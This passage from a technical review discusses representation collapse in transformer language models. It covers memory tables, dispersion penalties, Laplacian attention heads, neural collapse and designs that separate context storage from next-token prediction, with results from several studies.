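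It also has no version that uses the same tables only at the input. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Jaiswal and colleagues turned off the memory in one layer at a time. In the 24-block model, turning off the memory in layer 0 raised perplexity more than tenfold on every dataset, and turning it off in layer 1 raised perplexity by 8–13%. The increase was less than about 2% for each of layers 4 to 12, then peaked again at layer 13.

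The model may therefore use the memory largely as a better input embedding. Before any learned rescaling, normalisation gives each memory vector a length of about 45, while a standard learned embedding of this width starts training at a length of about 0.9. If the ordinary embedding stays short, the first memory injection supplies most of what the early layers receive about the token. Turning the memory off in one middle layer does little harm, but this does not prove that the middle layers could all work without it, since it stays on in the other layers.

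Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, a paper from the company Meituan, found that strengthening the input signal can improve prediction by itself. In one of their models, the output of the first attention block was about ten times as long as the embedding, so the embedding contributed little to their sum. Scaling up or normalising the embedding lowered the loss by 0.02 nats.

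They also compared giving each layer its own table of token embeddings with adding a single table of short token sequences, or n-grams, at the input, using the same number of extra parameters. The n-gram table did better. Putting n-gram tables in every layer was mostly no better than using n-grams at the input alone. This suggests that what the table contains matters more than repeated access to it, although the finding may not apply to TIDE, which adds the table's output to the stream, whereas their layers multiply it into the feed-forward block.

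One of their results does support the idea that input information fades. The input table's advantage over a model with other extra parameters shrank when the network had more than 20 of their double layers. They attribute this to the embedding making up a smaller part of the residual stream at greater depth.

Engram controls more strictly for the number of parameters. Cheng and colleagues started with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward blocks but uses only a few for each token. They removed some of these blocks and used the freed parameters for a lookup-table memory, so both models had 26.7 billion parameters and used the same amount of computation. With the memory, the loss on a broad text collection fell from 1.960 to 1.950, and accuracy on the MMLU exam questions rose from 57.4% to 60.4%. A lookup table can therefore be a better use of parameters than more feed-forward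 blocks.

Cheng and colleagues also moved one memory module of fixed size to different depths in a smaller, 12-layer model. It worked best at layer 2, where the loss was 1.770, compared with 1.808 without the memory. Its benefit declined at deeper layers. If the main problem were that the middle layers had lost the tokens, adding the memory later should have helped more. Cheng and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the early layers no longer having to join tokens into familiar names and phrases. In their large model, the states after layer 5 were most similar to those after about layer 12 of the baseline.

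Other results also support this argument. In *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025), adding embeddings for n-grams reduced the perplexity of a 419-million-parameter model from 26.1 to 23.4. An ordinary model with 589 million parameters, the same total as the extended model, scored 24.7. With much larger additions, the advantage disappeared. An extended model with 1,439 million parameters in total scored 22.1, while an ordinary model with 1,099 million scored 21.9. However, the larger ordinary models need more computation when in use.

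A model may also learn to make little use of such a memory. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the two Metis-1.6 models, describes an n-gram memory based on Engram. By the end of training, its contribution was everywhere less than 0.85% of the length of the residual stream vector, and removing it did almost no harm. These models already combine neighbouring tokens in their first two layers, before the memory is added, so they may have needed it less than an ordinary transformer would.

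Better training of rare tokens is another possible source of TIDE's gains, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* found that a small transformer predicted frequent tokens better when the embeddings of rare tokens were left untrained than when they were trained.

### Spreading the states directly

The argument for harm can also be tested without adding a table. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (a different team from Liu and Zhang's), add a penalty to the training loss when token states point in similar directions. For every pair of states in a sequence, let θᵢⱼ be the angle between them. With their standard settings, the training loss becomes

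prediction loss + 0.1 · ln Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ/π)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Larger angles make the penalty smaller.

They trained a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture on 156 billion tokens, with and without the penalty. Average accuracy on ten tasks was 34.84% without the penalty and 36.01% with it, but accuracy fell on four of the tasks. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 7.4 points, while the average gain on the other nine tasks was about 0.5 points. The paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

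In a cheaper experiment, Liu and colleagues continued training existing models on 200 million tokens and repeated each run with three random seeds. These are the average accuracies on the same ten tasks:

| Training | GPT-2 | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 34.95% | 45.93% | 54.57% |
| With angle penalty | 35.61% | 47.45% | 55.68% |
| With distance penalty | 35.42% | 46.23% | 46.22% |
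| With periodic resets of the embedding table | 35.36% | 46.79% | 53.89% |

The angle penalty did best in all three models, which is the clearest evidence here that more diverse states can help. But spreading the states is not enough by itself, because a penalty that pushed them apart by distance reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B by more than 8 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the distance penalty's instability to the difficulty of balancing it against a second penalty on the states' length.

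The improvement does not show that the model recovered lost distinctions either. The penalty uses uncentred states, so the model can reduce it by shrinking the part that all tokens share, without making the differences between tokens easier to read. The penalty also acts on every layer during training and may improve learning in other ways. Probes for token identity, or tests on pairs such as "their" and "there", could distinguish between these explanations.

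Liu and colleagues also report that larger models collapse less, and they take this as a reason for those models' better performance. Their main measure is the rank correlation between depth and average cosine similarity, which shows whether states become more alike with depth but not how alike they are. It reaches its maximum of 1 even if the similarity rises steadily from only 0.10 to 0.12, which leaves the states very different.

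### A side path for long contexts

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, try to prevent collapse by changing how tokens exchange information. They leave attention as it is and add a second path in parallel:

new state = old state + attention + g · weighted average of recent states

The averaging window doubles with each layer, from one token at the bottom to thousands near the top. The strength g depends only on the layer and the text length. The whole path has about 50 trainable parameters, so added parameters cannot explain its effect, though they might explain TIDE's.

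To measure collapse, Tao and colleagues use the "stable rank", which is the total squared length of all the states divided by the largest part that lies along one direction. It is 1 if all the states lie on a single line. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices, and compared it with two extended versions:

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | Stable rank | Average cosine |
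|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.1% | 25.9% | 1.40 | 0.21 |
| LoRA | 36.0% | 28.0% | 1.36 | 0.22 |
| LoRA and gated attention | 23.2% | 24.8% | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| LoRA and side path | 37.8% | 29.3% | 1.93 | 0.18 |

The side path had both the highest accuracy and the highest stable rank. Gated attention also produced more diverse states than LoRA alone, but its accuracy fell to about the 25% expected from guessing. All four models' HellaSwag scores are also close to guessing, so the MMLU result is more informative.

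The gains are much larger on long texts. Tao and colleagues trained models with about 110 million parameters from scratch on texts of 1,000 tokens, in which the model had to connect distant facts. At 8,000 tokens, the ordinary transformer answered 23.8% of the questions correctly, and the model with the side path answered 83.2%. The ordinary model's stable rank fell as the texts grew longer, while the side path kept it higher. On RULER, another long-context test, the fine-tuned model with the side path scored 60.4% at 32,000 tokens, compared with 57.5% for LoRA alone and 59.6% before fine-tuning.

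These results do not show that greater diversity caused the improvement, because the side path also gives distant tokens a fixed route to the current position. That route could help even if the states stayed equally similar. MMLU accuracy fell from 37.8% to between 21.2% and 34.8% when Tao and colleagues fixed the strength g, gave every layer the same window or weighted all the states in a window equally. It rose to 38.7% when every layer used all the window sizes at once. They report no stable ranks for any of these versions, so the ablations cannot show whether accuracy rises with diversity.

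Stable rank has the same weakness as other measures on uncentred states. In the earlier example, four states with a large shared part have a stable rank of 1.007, although a linear reader can tell the four tokens apart perfectly. A single very long state, such as that of a first token with a massive activation, can also bring stable rank close to 1. The side path might raise stable rank by changing these large components without changing the information about individual tokens.

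## Grouping of hidden states by next token

If two texts have the same continuation, the output head does not need the information that distinguishes them, so the model can give both the same top-layer hidden state without predicting worse. Some collapse of hidden states may therefore be a sign of good prediction, though attempts to spread them apart assume that a model predicts better when its states stay different.

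### What the output head requires

Let h and h′ be the top states of two prompts after the final normalisation, and let U(v) be the output vector of token v. The two prompts get the same probability for every token only if

(U(v) − U(w)) · (h − h′) = 0 for every pair of tokens v and w

A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than a state has coordinates, so the differences U(v) − U(w) normally span the space. The equation then holds only if h = h′, so a model that makes exactly the same prediction for two prompts must give them the same normalised top state. If the predictions are only close, the states can still differ in directions that have little effect on the prediction. The argument applies only to the top state, because later positions also use the lower states.

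Training also pushes hidden states to group by next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that the loss pulls each top-layer state towards the output vector of the next token and away from those of all other tokens. In its tests, a probe predicted the next token with accuracy 15 to 20 percentage points higher from hidden states than from combined attention values.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves a related result for token embeddings. Two tokens that occur in exactly the same contexts get the same embedding if prediction is perfect, and nearly the same one if the error is small. The embeddings of tokens with meaningfully different contexts remain separated. By this account, some of the similarity between the embeddings of words such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" reflects how people use those words.

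### Neural collapse

Researchers first described this kind of grouping in image classifiers, where it is known as neural collapse. When training continues long after the classifier has stopped making errors, four things happen in the top layer:

1. The states of all images in a class bunch around one point, the class mean.
2. After centring, the class means have equal lengths and are all equally far apart.
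3. Each class's output vector points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The classifier's choice is always the class with the nearest mean.

A language model is also a classifier if each possible next token counts as a class. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, tested whether the same pattern appears there, although language modelling violates all four of the usual conditions for it:

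| Usual condition | Language models in the test |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than the state has coordinates | 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 coordinates |
| Equally common classes | 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| One correct class for each input | "Once upon a time" precedes a comma only about three-quarters of the time |
| Training until the loss is close to zero | 1 to 10 passes through the data |

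The third violation rules out complete collapse. The prompt "Once upon a time" has a single top state, but that state belongs to the class of the comma and to the classes of several other tokens. One state cannot equal several class means unless those means are identical.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on simple children's stories, and compared the mean hidden states for each next token. In larger and longer-trained models, states with the same next token varied less relative to the distance between means, the means were spread more evenly, and the model more often chose the token whose mean was nearest. The output vectors did not align better with the means. The three changes correlated with better prediction of new text. Some correlation remained among models that differed only in their random seeds, so size and training time do not explain all of it.

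The first trend may be partly an artefact. Wu and Papyan divide the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means. If every state doubles in length, this measure falls to a quarter, even though the states' relative positions are unchanged. Abrahao used the same measure in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and found a 145-fold improvement from small to large Pythia models, but now attributes a factor of 64 to the larger models' greater width. When the second power replaced the fourth, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. The agreement with the nearest mean does not have this problem.

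### Contexts with the same possible continuations

Most contexts allow several next tokens, so a theory of language models has to account for contexts that share some of them. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) show in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* that two contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up with hidden states that point in the same direction, even if the probabilities of those tokens differ.

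Suppose only a comma or "there" can follow two contexts. In the first, the comma has a probability of 75%, and in the second it has 50%. For the model to match these probabilities, the comma's score must exceed the score of "there" by ln 3, or about 1.1, in the first context and by 0 in the second. Training also keeps raising both tokens' scores above those of all other tokens. It does this through a component of length R that both contexts share and that grows without limit. In suitable coordinates, the two states are

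(R, 1.1) and (R, 0)

Their cosine similarity is 0.994 when R is 10 and 0.99994 when R is 100. The second coordinate still gives the exact probabilities, so the growing similarity does not make the model's predictions worse.

The theory assumes that each context's hidden state can take any value, that the state has at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Large language models meet none of these conditions. Zhao and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a four-layer transformer with 128 coordinates and a vocabulary of 104 tokens, trained on about 400 distinct contexts.

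### Laplacian heads

Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, changed attention in a way that makes it easier for a model to group tokens. Let zᵢ be the normalised state at position i, aᵢ the attention-weighted average of the states that position i can see, and W the product of a head's value and output matrices. An ordinary head adds Waᵢ to the residual stream. A Laplacian head adds

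W(zᵢ − aᵢ)

The change uses the difference between a token and its surroundings, and adds no parameters. Its name comes from the graph Laplacian, an operator that describes how heat spreads through a network.

The earlier example of two tokens with states m + d and m − d shows what each kind of head can do. Both heads attend equally to the two positions, and W multiplies vectors by a single number:

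| Head | New states | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | m ± d | 0 |
| Ordinary, W = 0.5 | 1.5m ± d | 0.38 |
| Laplacian, W = 0.5 | m ± 1.5d | −0.38 |
| Laplacian, W = −0.5 | m ± 0.5d | 0.60 |

The ordinary head changes only the shared part, and the Laplacian head changes only the difference. A Laplacian head can spread tokens apart or pull them together, depending on the W learned in training.

Zhang and Papyan trained models of three sizes on web text and replaced anywhere from none to all of the heads in every layer. Within each size, all models had the same number of parameters, the same amount of training text and the same learning-rate schedule, and nearly all configurations had four random seeds. The results are in bits per byte, the prediction loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so lower is better:

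| Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Training tokens | No Laplacian heads | All Laplacian heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 12 | 6 | 1.32 billion | 0.8775 | 0.8741 |
| 477 million | 20 | 10 | 5.22 billion | 0.7624 | 0.7570 |
| 1.45 billion | 30 | 15 | 16.68 billion | 0.6850 | 0.6790 |

The improvement grew from 0.4% in the smallest model to 0.9% in the largest. Prediction improved roughly steadily as the number of Laplacian heads rose, and models with only Laplacian heads did best. Average accuracy on 22 other tasks also generally rose.

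The states also became smoother, meaning that the tokens of a text varied in fewer directions. Zhang and Papyan centred the states of each text and counted how many directions hold 99% of the variance. The count was substantially lower with Laplacian heads. Variance stayed about the same in the strongest directions but shrank in the many weaker ones. They measured normalised states, so one very long first-token state could not dominate the result. But they measured only in the second-to-last layer, between the attention and feed-forward parts, so the results do not show how smoothness develops with depth.

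They then grouped the states by next token and split the total variance into a part within groups and a part between group means. With more Laplacian heads, the share between groups rose. The states had therefore lost variety mostly within groups, where it did not help to tell next tokens apart, which is a form of neural collapse.

### Does the smoothing cause the improvement?

The experiment shows that a model can have smoother states and still predict better, so smoothness alone is not evidence of damage. No run varied only smoothness, so the experiment does not establish whether smoothing caused the improvement.

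Besides changing smoothness, a Laplacian head gives each position a direct linear path from its own state, because the head's output is Wzᵢ − Waᵢ. This path might help regardless of what happens to the differences between tokens. Heads that add W(zᵢ + aᵢ) would have the same path without the subtraction, but Zhang and Papyan did not train a model with them. A Laplacian head can also switch off by attending only to its own position, because zᵢ − aᵢ is then zero. Ordinary heads usually need an attention sink to do this.

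Better prediction may also cause stronger grouping, rather than result from it. If a model predicts better for any reason, its top-layer hidden states depend more clearly on the next token, which raises the share of variance between groups.

In image classification on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 81.45% without Laplacian heads, 82.73% with three per layer and 82.32% with all twelve. The hidden states kept getting more alike as the number of Laplacian heads rose, so even if smoothing caused the gains in accuracy, more smoothing did not always help.

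The result could be consistent with the finding by Liu, Sun and colleagues that a penalty pushing states apart by angle improves accuracy. A model can satisfy this penalty by shrinking only the shared part of the states, and the differences between tokens could still fill fewer directions.

### How much variation remains

In trained models, states with the same next token are still far from identical. Abrahao measured how far in 14 models of the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The method has three steps:

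1. Run the model on Wikipedia text, take the states one layer below the top and group them by the token that actually came next.
2. Calculate the mean state for each next token, and sort these means into ten categories with a clustering algorithm.
3. Split the total variance into the spread of states around their token's mean, the spread of token means around their category's mean, and the spread of category means around the overall mean.

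These three parts add up exactly to the total. The table shows their shares in five of the models:

| Model | Within one next token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost on a line, 79–91% of the variance in hidden states was among those with the same next token. The share did not change consistently with model size. It also stayed about the same when Abrahao increased the number of next tokens from about 500 to more than 24,000.

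Abrahao interprets this variance as stored context. Since a state depends only on the text up to its position, the variance must come from differences in context, but the model may not use all of it. Some of the variance also reflects uncertainty about the next token. Among states that precede a comma, the model gives the comma a high probability in some cases and a low one in others, and these predictions need different top states even if the states store no other information about the context. A large share of variance within one next token therefore does not show that contexts with the same predicted probabilities have distinct states. Testing that would require grouping the states by the model's full set of predicted probabilities.

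### A limit on collapse

Abrahao also proves that a category of next tokens cannot collapse to one point if the model uses context to choose between them. The proof covers categories of two tokens, such as "is" and "are". Let q be the probability of "is" given that one of the two comes next, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Let I be the average information, in nats, that the context gives about the choice. If the output vectors of the two tokens are at most R apart, the average squared distance D of the states from their mean satisfies

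D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof combines three facts:

1. If the context gives information about the choice, q must vary between contexts. Its variance is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I.
2. The probability q depends on the score difference between the tokens through a logistic curve, whose slope is never more than 1/4. The variance of the score difference must therefore be at least 16 times the variance of q.
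3. The score difference is a dot product of the state with a vector of length at most R, so its variance is at most R²D.

For example, suppose q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37 nats, so the variance of the score difference must be at least 1.47. Its actual value is 4.83. If the output vectors are 1 apart, D must also be at least 1.47.

The bound allows contexts with the same prediction to share a hidden state. In the example, two points are enough, one for all contexts with q = 0.9 and one for all with q = 0.1. The bound therefore rules out the collapse of a whole category to a single point, but it does not explain why states with the same next token differ so much.

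The bound is proved for pairs of tokens. It held for all 286 pairs that Abrahao checked in four models, but the median variance of the score difference was 21 times the required minimum. For categories of more than two tokens, the bound is only a conjecture. Even if it is true, Abrahao expects it to be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for categories of about 500 tokens.

### Where context affects the choice

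If the need to choose between tokens keeps states apart, states should be more spread out in categories where the choice depends more on context. Abrahao tested this in the same four models, sorting the tokens in four ways, three by clustering and one by part of speech. In all 16 combinations of model and sorting, the token means were farther apart in categories where context gave more information about which token came next. In the combinations with more than ten categories, the rank correlation was 0.58 to 0.85.

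Part of this relationship could be circular because the same model supplied both the states and the estimates of information. To check this, Abrahao also estimated the information from word counts alone and found a correlation of 0.68 after controlling for the size and variety of the categories. With parts of speech as categories, one model's information estimates also predicted the spread in a different model, with a median correlation of 0.76. Circularity is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is still correlational.

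The total variance within a category had no consistent relationship with this information. The bound applies to the total variance, so it does not by itself predict the effect in the token means. Abrahao suggests that the token means show the effect because they tend to vary together with the output vectors. The large variance around each token's mean seems to depend on something else.

### Grouping during training

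In image classifiers, grouping strengthens towards the end of training. Abrahao measured the share of variance between categories at training checkpoints of language models and found a different pattern. In Pythia, this share started at about 3%, jumped between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In Pythia-1B, it mostly kept falling, to 4.6%.

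OLMo-2-1B, a model from another developer, followed a similar course:

| Training tokens | Share of variance between categories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| about 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Prediction kept improving during training while grouping by category rose, fell and partly recovered. Stronger grouping is therefore not a reliable sign of a better model within one training run, even if models with more token-level collapse tend to predict better.

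*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) uses artificial languages to show how grouping can change if training goes on much longer. It starts from the observation that long contexts rarely occur twice in training text. Each context therefore usually has only one recorded next token, so shared continuations cannot explain why models learn that two contexts are similar.

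In the simplest language studied, each context consists of an ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct next token for this example is "red circle". There are 800 contexts and eight possible answers. After 30 passes through the data, the hidden states reflected shared attributes, so states for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares. After 10,000 passes, the states of the larger models depended mostly on the answer, and states for different answers were about equally far apart. Both patterns were strongest in the larger models. Similarities based on colour and shape could last longer in the layers below the top.

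Even complete collapse of this kind would leave colour readable. Eight equally spaced points span seven dimensions, so a linear probe can separate any four of them from the other four and could still tell red from blue perfectly. However, the distances between the points would no longer show which answers share a colour. The ID number, which does not affect the answer, would be lost.

Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never reach this final stage. Zhao and colleagues do not determine how their results apply to training on fresh text.

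### Collapse at the lowest possible loss

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, found an extreme case in which states collapse while the loss is almost the lowest possible. They trained a six-layer network to fill in masked tokens in sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, and the network had feed-forward layers and residual connections but no attention. They compared a chain that forgets its past within about 5 steps with one that takes about 31:

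| | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank at the input | 14.4 | 11.2 |
| Effective rank at the top | 1.7 | about 8–11 throughout the layers |
| Lowest possible loss for this network | 2.722 nats | 2.212 nats |
| Final loss above that minimum | 0.001 nats | 0.009 nats |

Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards information irrelevant to prediction and keeps what is relevant. Their setup does not support the claim that it keeps relevant information. Without attention, the network cannot use neighbouring tokens, and every masked position enters as the same vector of zeros. As they acknowledge, the best it can do for either chain is to predict how common each token is overall. The long-memory network therefore kept its states diverse even though it could not use that diversity.

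They also measured the effective rank on unmasked positions, while the loss counted only masked ones, so the collapsed states played no part in the predictions being scored. The network processes each position separately, so each layer contains at most 16 different states, one per token. They did not centre these states, so all 16 tokens could have remained readable despite the low effective rank. The experiment shows that a low effective rank can accompany nearly perfect performance, but not that good prediction requires it.

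### Direction and length

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested whether hidden states that are close together give similar next-token probabilities. They took the state at the fourth token from the end of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured closeness by angle and by ordinary distance, which also depends on the states' lengths. In roughly the last third of the layers, states at a smaller angle to each other gave more similar predictions. Distance had no stable relationship with the predictions. When all the states came from the same final token, a full stop, both measures tracked the similarity of predictions increasingly well with depth.

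A later experiment changed the direction and length of the last token's hidden state separately while the models answered questions such as which month comes four months after March. In the last third of the layers, turning the state towards the average direction for a different answer, while keeping its length, shifted the models' output towards that answer. Changing only the length had no such effect in any layer.

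This is expected at the top layer, because the output head cannot use length alone. The result is more informative for the layers just below, where length could have mattered by changing the relative weight of what the remaining layers add.

Haim and McNamee conclude that the length of a hidden state holds information about the token and its context that does not determine the prediction. They infer this because ordinary distance between states does not match the predictions, and they did not try to read the context from the lengths. Some of the variance that Abrahao found among states with the same next token could be variation in length, which has little effect on the prediction. But length is only one number per state, so any detailed record of the context must lie mostly in the state's direction.

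## The conflict between storing context and predicting

Grouping hidden states by next token suits the output head, but later positions need information about earlier text. Below the top layer, each hidden state has to serve both purposes. Experiments that use a separate vector for each purpose show where the two conflict and why a model may not need the token information lost in its last layers.

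### Two terms in the training gradient

Training changes the weights according to the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. For a text of T tokens, the loss ℒ is the average of the losses ℓᵢ at the T − 1 positions that have a next token.

The model uses the same weights θ at every position. Monea and colleagues treat the weights at position i as a separate copy, θᵢ, and add up the effect of every copy on the loss at every position j. Attention only looks backwards, so a change at position i cannot affect the loss at an earlier position, and all terms with j < i are zero. The others form two groups:

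∇ℒ = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [ ∇ℓᵢ + Σ ∇ℓⱼ ], with the inner sum over j > i and all gradients taken with respect to θᵢ

The first term in the brackets improves the prediction at position i. The second, the storage term, improves predictions at later positions through the keys and values from position i.

In the example "Mira Voss thanked Mira", the prediction term at position 2 makes "thanked" more likely after "Voss". The storage term includes the loss at position 4. The induction head there can find "Voss" only if the state at position 2 also holds a copy of "Mira", which predicting "thanked" may not require.

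Only the output head uses the top state, so the storage term does not reach that state, and training does not push it to store information for later positions.

A gradient can have one term for prediction and another for storage without the two conflicting. Suppose a state has one coordinate x, with a prediction loss of (x − 1)² and a storage loss of (x + 1)². The total loss is lowest at x = 0, where it is 2. If the state has a second coordinate, each loss can depend on a different coordinate, and the total can be 0. Real states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so storage and prediction conflict only if they need the same directions or the same weights.

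Wu and colleagues trained models without the storage term, so that no gradient from later positions reached earlier ones, to distinguish two explanations for why states contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes features that are useless for the current prediction but help later ones. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help the current prediction also help later ones. An artificial task gave clear evidence of pre-caching. The results for language models fitted breadcrumbs better, although pre-caching increased with model size. If breadcrumbs were the whole explanation, separating storage from prediction should bring little benefit.

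### A separate vector for each purpose

Monea and colleagues put a learned placeholder after every input token, which gives each position two vectors. The first starts from the token and stays available to all later positions. The second starts from the placeholder, attends to the first, and is used for the prediction. Only the next 64 positions can attend to this second vector. Both vectors pass through the same layers with the same weights.

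The gain could come from the extra memory or the extra computation instead of the separation, so they trained two controls:

- **Double memory** keeps every prediction vector available permanently, so prediction vectors also have to serve later positions.
- **Delayed state** uses the second vector for both prediction and permanent storage. It needs as much computation as the separated model, but doesn't separate the two purposes.

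They trained models of five sizes on 20 billion tokens of web text. The table shows the loss on new text in nats:

| Parameters | Standard | Double memory | Delayed state | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

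The separated model improved on the standard one by 0.042 nats at the smallest size and 0.068 at the largest. Its average accuracy on five tasks was 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points higher. Double memory did worse than separation even though it could, in principle, learn to ignore old prediction vectors, so a lack of memory cannot explain the difference.

Extra computation explains much of the gain. Delayed state achieved half of the improvement at 53 million parameters and 71% at 1.68 billion. Separation's remaining advantage was about 0.02 nats at every size. The total gain grew with model size in these results, but all of that growth came from the part that delayed state also achieved. Monea and colleagues expect the total gain to keep growing in larger models.

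Separation also works only in one direction. When the model instead predicted from the token's own vector and stored context in the second one, its loss was higher at every window size tested, and it did very badly with small windows.

Two further measurements support the idea that the vectors specialise. In the separated model, later losses contributed more gradient to the storage vectors, relative to the current loss, than they did to the states of a standard transformer. This partly follows from the design, because the current loss reaches the storage vectors only indirectly. In a more informative test, Monea and colleagues limited the permanent memory of trained models to the last 64 tokens. The loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated model as in the delayed-state one, so the separated model relied more heavily on information from beyond the last 64 tokens.

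The main results come from one run per model. At 131 million parameters, three shorter runs of each type confirmed that separation beat both controls, by 0.015 and 0.016 nats. A bigger limitation is that the separated model needs 1.7 to 2 times as much computation per token. When total training computation was small, a larger standard transformer performed better for the same amount. Separation performed better only above about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, and its advantage was 0.020 nats at the largest amount tested.

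### Where the previous token disappears

Because Monea and colleagues' two vectors share weights, it is hard to tell which parts of the model store context and which predict. Kim (not the team behind *TULIP*) gave storage and prediction separate weights. One stack of layers, the storage tower, processes the text like an ordinary transformer. A second stack, the prediction tower, reads the storage tower through attention and makes the prediction, but writes nothing back to it. Kim compares two versions. In Two-tower, each prediction layer reads the storage layer at the same depth, and in Sequential, every prediction layer reads the top storage layer.

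Kim then trained linear probes to recover the previous token from each layer. In a standard 12-layer transformer, the probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell from about 12% to 2%. In the storage tower of Sequential, with 12 layers in each tower, the loss was only 2.03 nats at the top layer.

The table compares the top layers. For the standard transformer, both columns describe the same state:

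| Model | Previous token, from storage | Next token, from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, 12 layers | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| Monea and colleagues' design, 12 layers | 2.70 | 3.61 |
| Two-tower, 12 + 12 layers | 2.93 | 3.52 |
| Sequential, 12 + 12 layers | 2.03 | 3.51 |
| Sequential, 6 + 6 layers | 1.95 | 3.63 |

A probe that sees only the current token and knows which tokens tend to be neighbours would predict either the previous or the next token with a loss of about 5.24 nats. The storage towers' top states were not much better at predicting the next token, with losses of 4.8 to 5.1 nats, so they keep the previous token without becoming good next-token predictors. The models learned this storage during training, since the loss for the previous token was about 7.1 nats in untrained models.

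The prediction towers lost information about the previous token much as the standard transformer did. In Sequential, the loss for reading the previous token rose from 3.44 nats at prediction layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the next token became easier to read. Although the previous token was hard to read from the final prediction state, Sequential predicted text better than a standard 24-layer transformer that used the same computation.

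The drop in the standard transformer has little effect on later positions either, because 11 of the 12 attention blocks read states from layer 10 or lower, before the drop. Only the top block reads layer 11. At the position itself, the output head needs the scores for the next token, and the earlier layers could already use the previous token to compute them.

As with other linear probes, the loss could rise because information about the previous token is re-encoded rather than erased. The previous token can still be predicted better from the top state than from the current token alone.

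### How the prediction tower uses stored tokens

The two towers divide the steps of an induction head. In the storage tower, the head most focused on the preceding token gave that token 71–89% of its attention, compared with 17–39% in the prediction tower. Heads in the prediction tower attended more to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the "Mira" example, the storage tower would attach "Mira" to the state at "Voss", and the prediction tower would find that state when "Mira" appears again.

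Kim removed the three storage heads that attended most to the preceding token. This raised the loss on tokens that the model could copy from earlier text by 0.095 to 0.202 nats, depending on the model, while removing heads that paid little attention to the preceding token raised it by 0.007 to 0.020. Removing the storage heads raised the loss 1.9 to 3 times as much on copyable tokens as on all tokens. However, only the larger Sequential model passed every statistical test comparing these heads with random and similar heads.

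For the patching test, Kim corrupted an earlier passage so that the wrong token preceded the word to be copied, then restored the output of one storage head. This recovered 23–50% of the lost score difference in both runs of both Sequential models and in one of the two runs of each Two-tower model. In the other run of each Two-tower model, it recovered only 9–10%, which is within the range that unrelated patches can produce. One head is sometimes enough for a partial recovery, but the match usually depends on several. In one Two-tower model, restoring the keys of all heads recovered 77%, while restoring those of the three strongest recovered 25%.

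Kim also restricted the prediction towers to reading the 64 nearest storage positions, without retraining them, and their loss rose by 0.32 to 0.40 nats. The same limit raised the standard transformer's loss by 0.36 nats, so dependence on distant text is not specific to separated models.

In the larger Two-tower model, the loss rose by 0.18 nats when the prediction tower could read only the last five storage layers, but by 0.97 nats when it could read only the first six. The upper storage layers therefore contain most of the information needed for prediction. However, this model had learned to read every layer, and one trained to read fewer might adapt.

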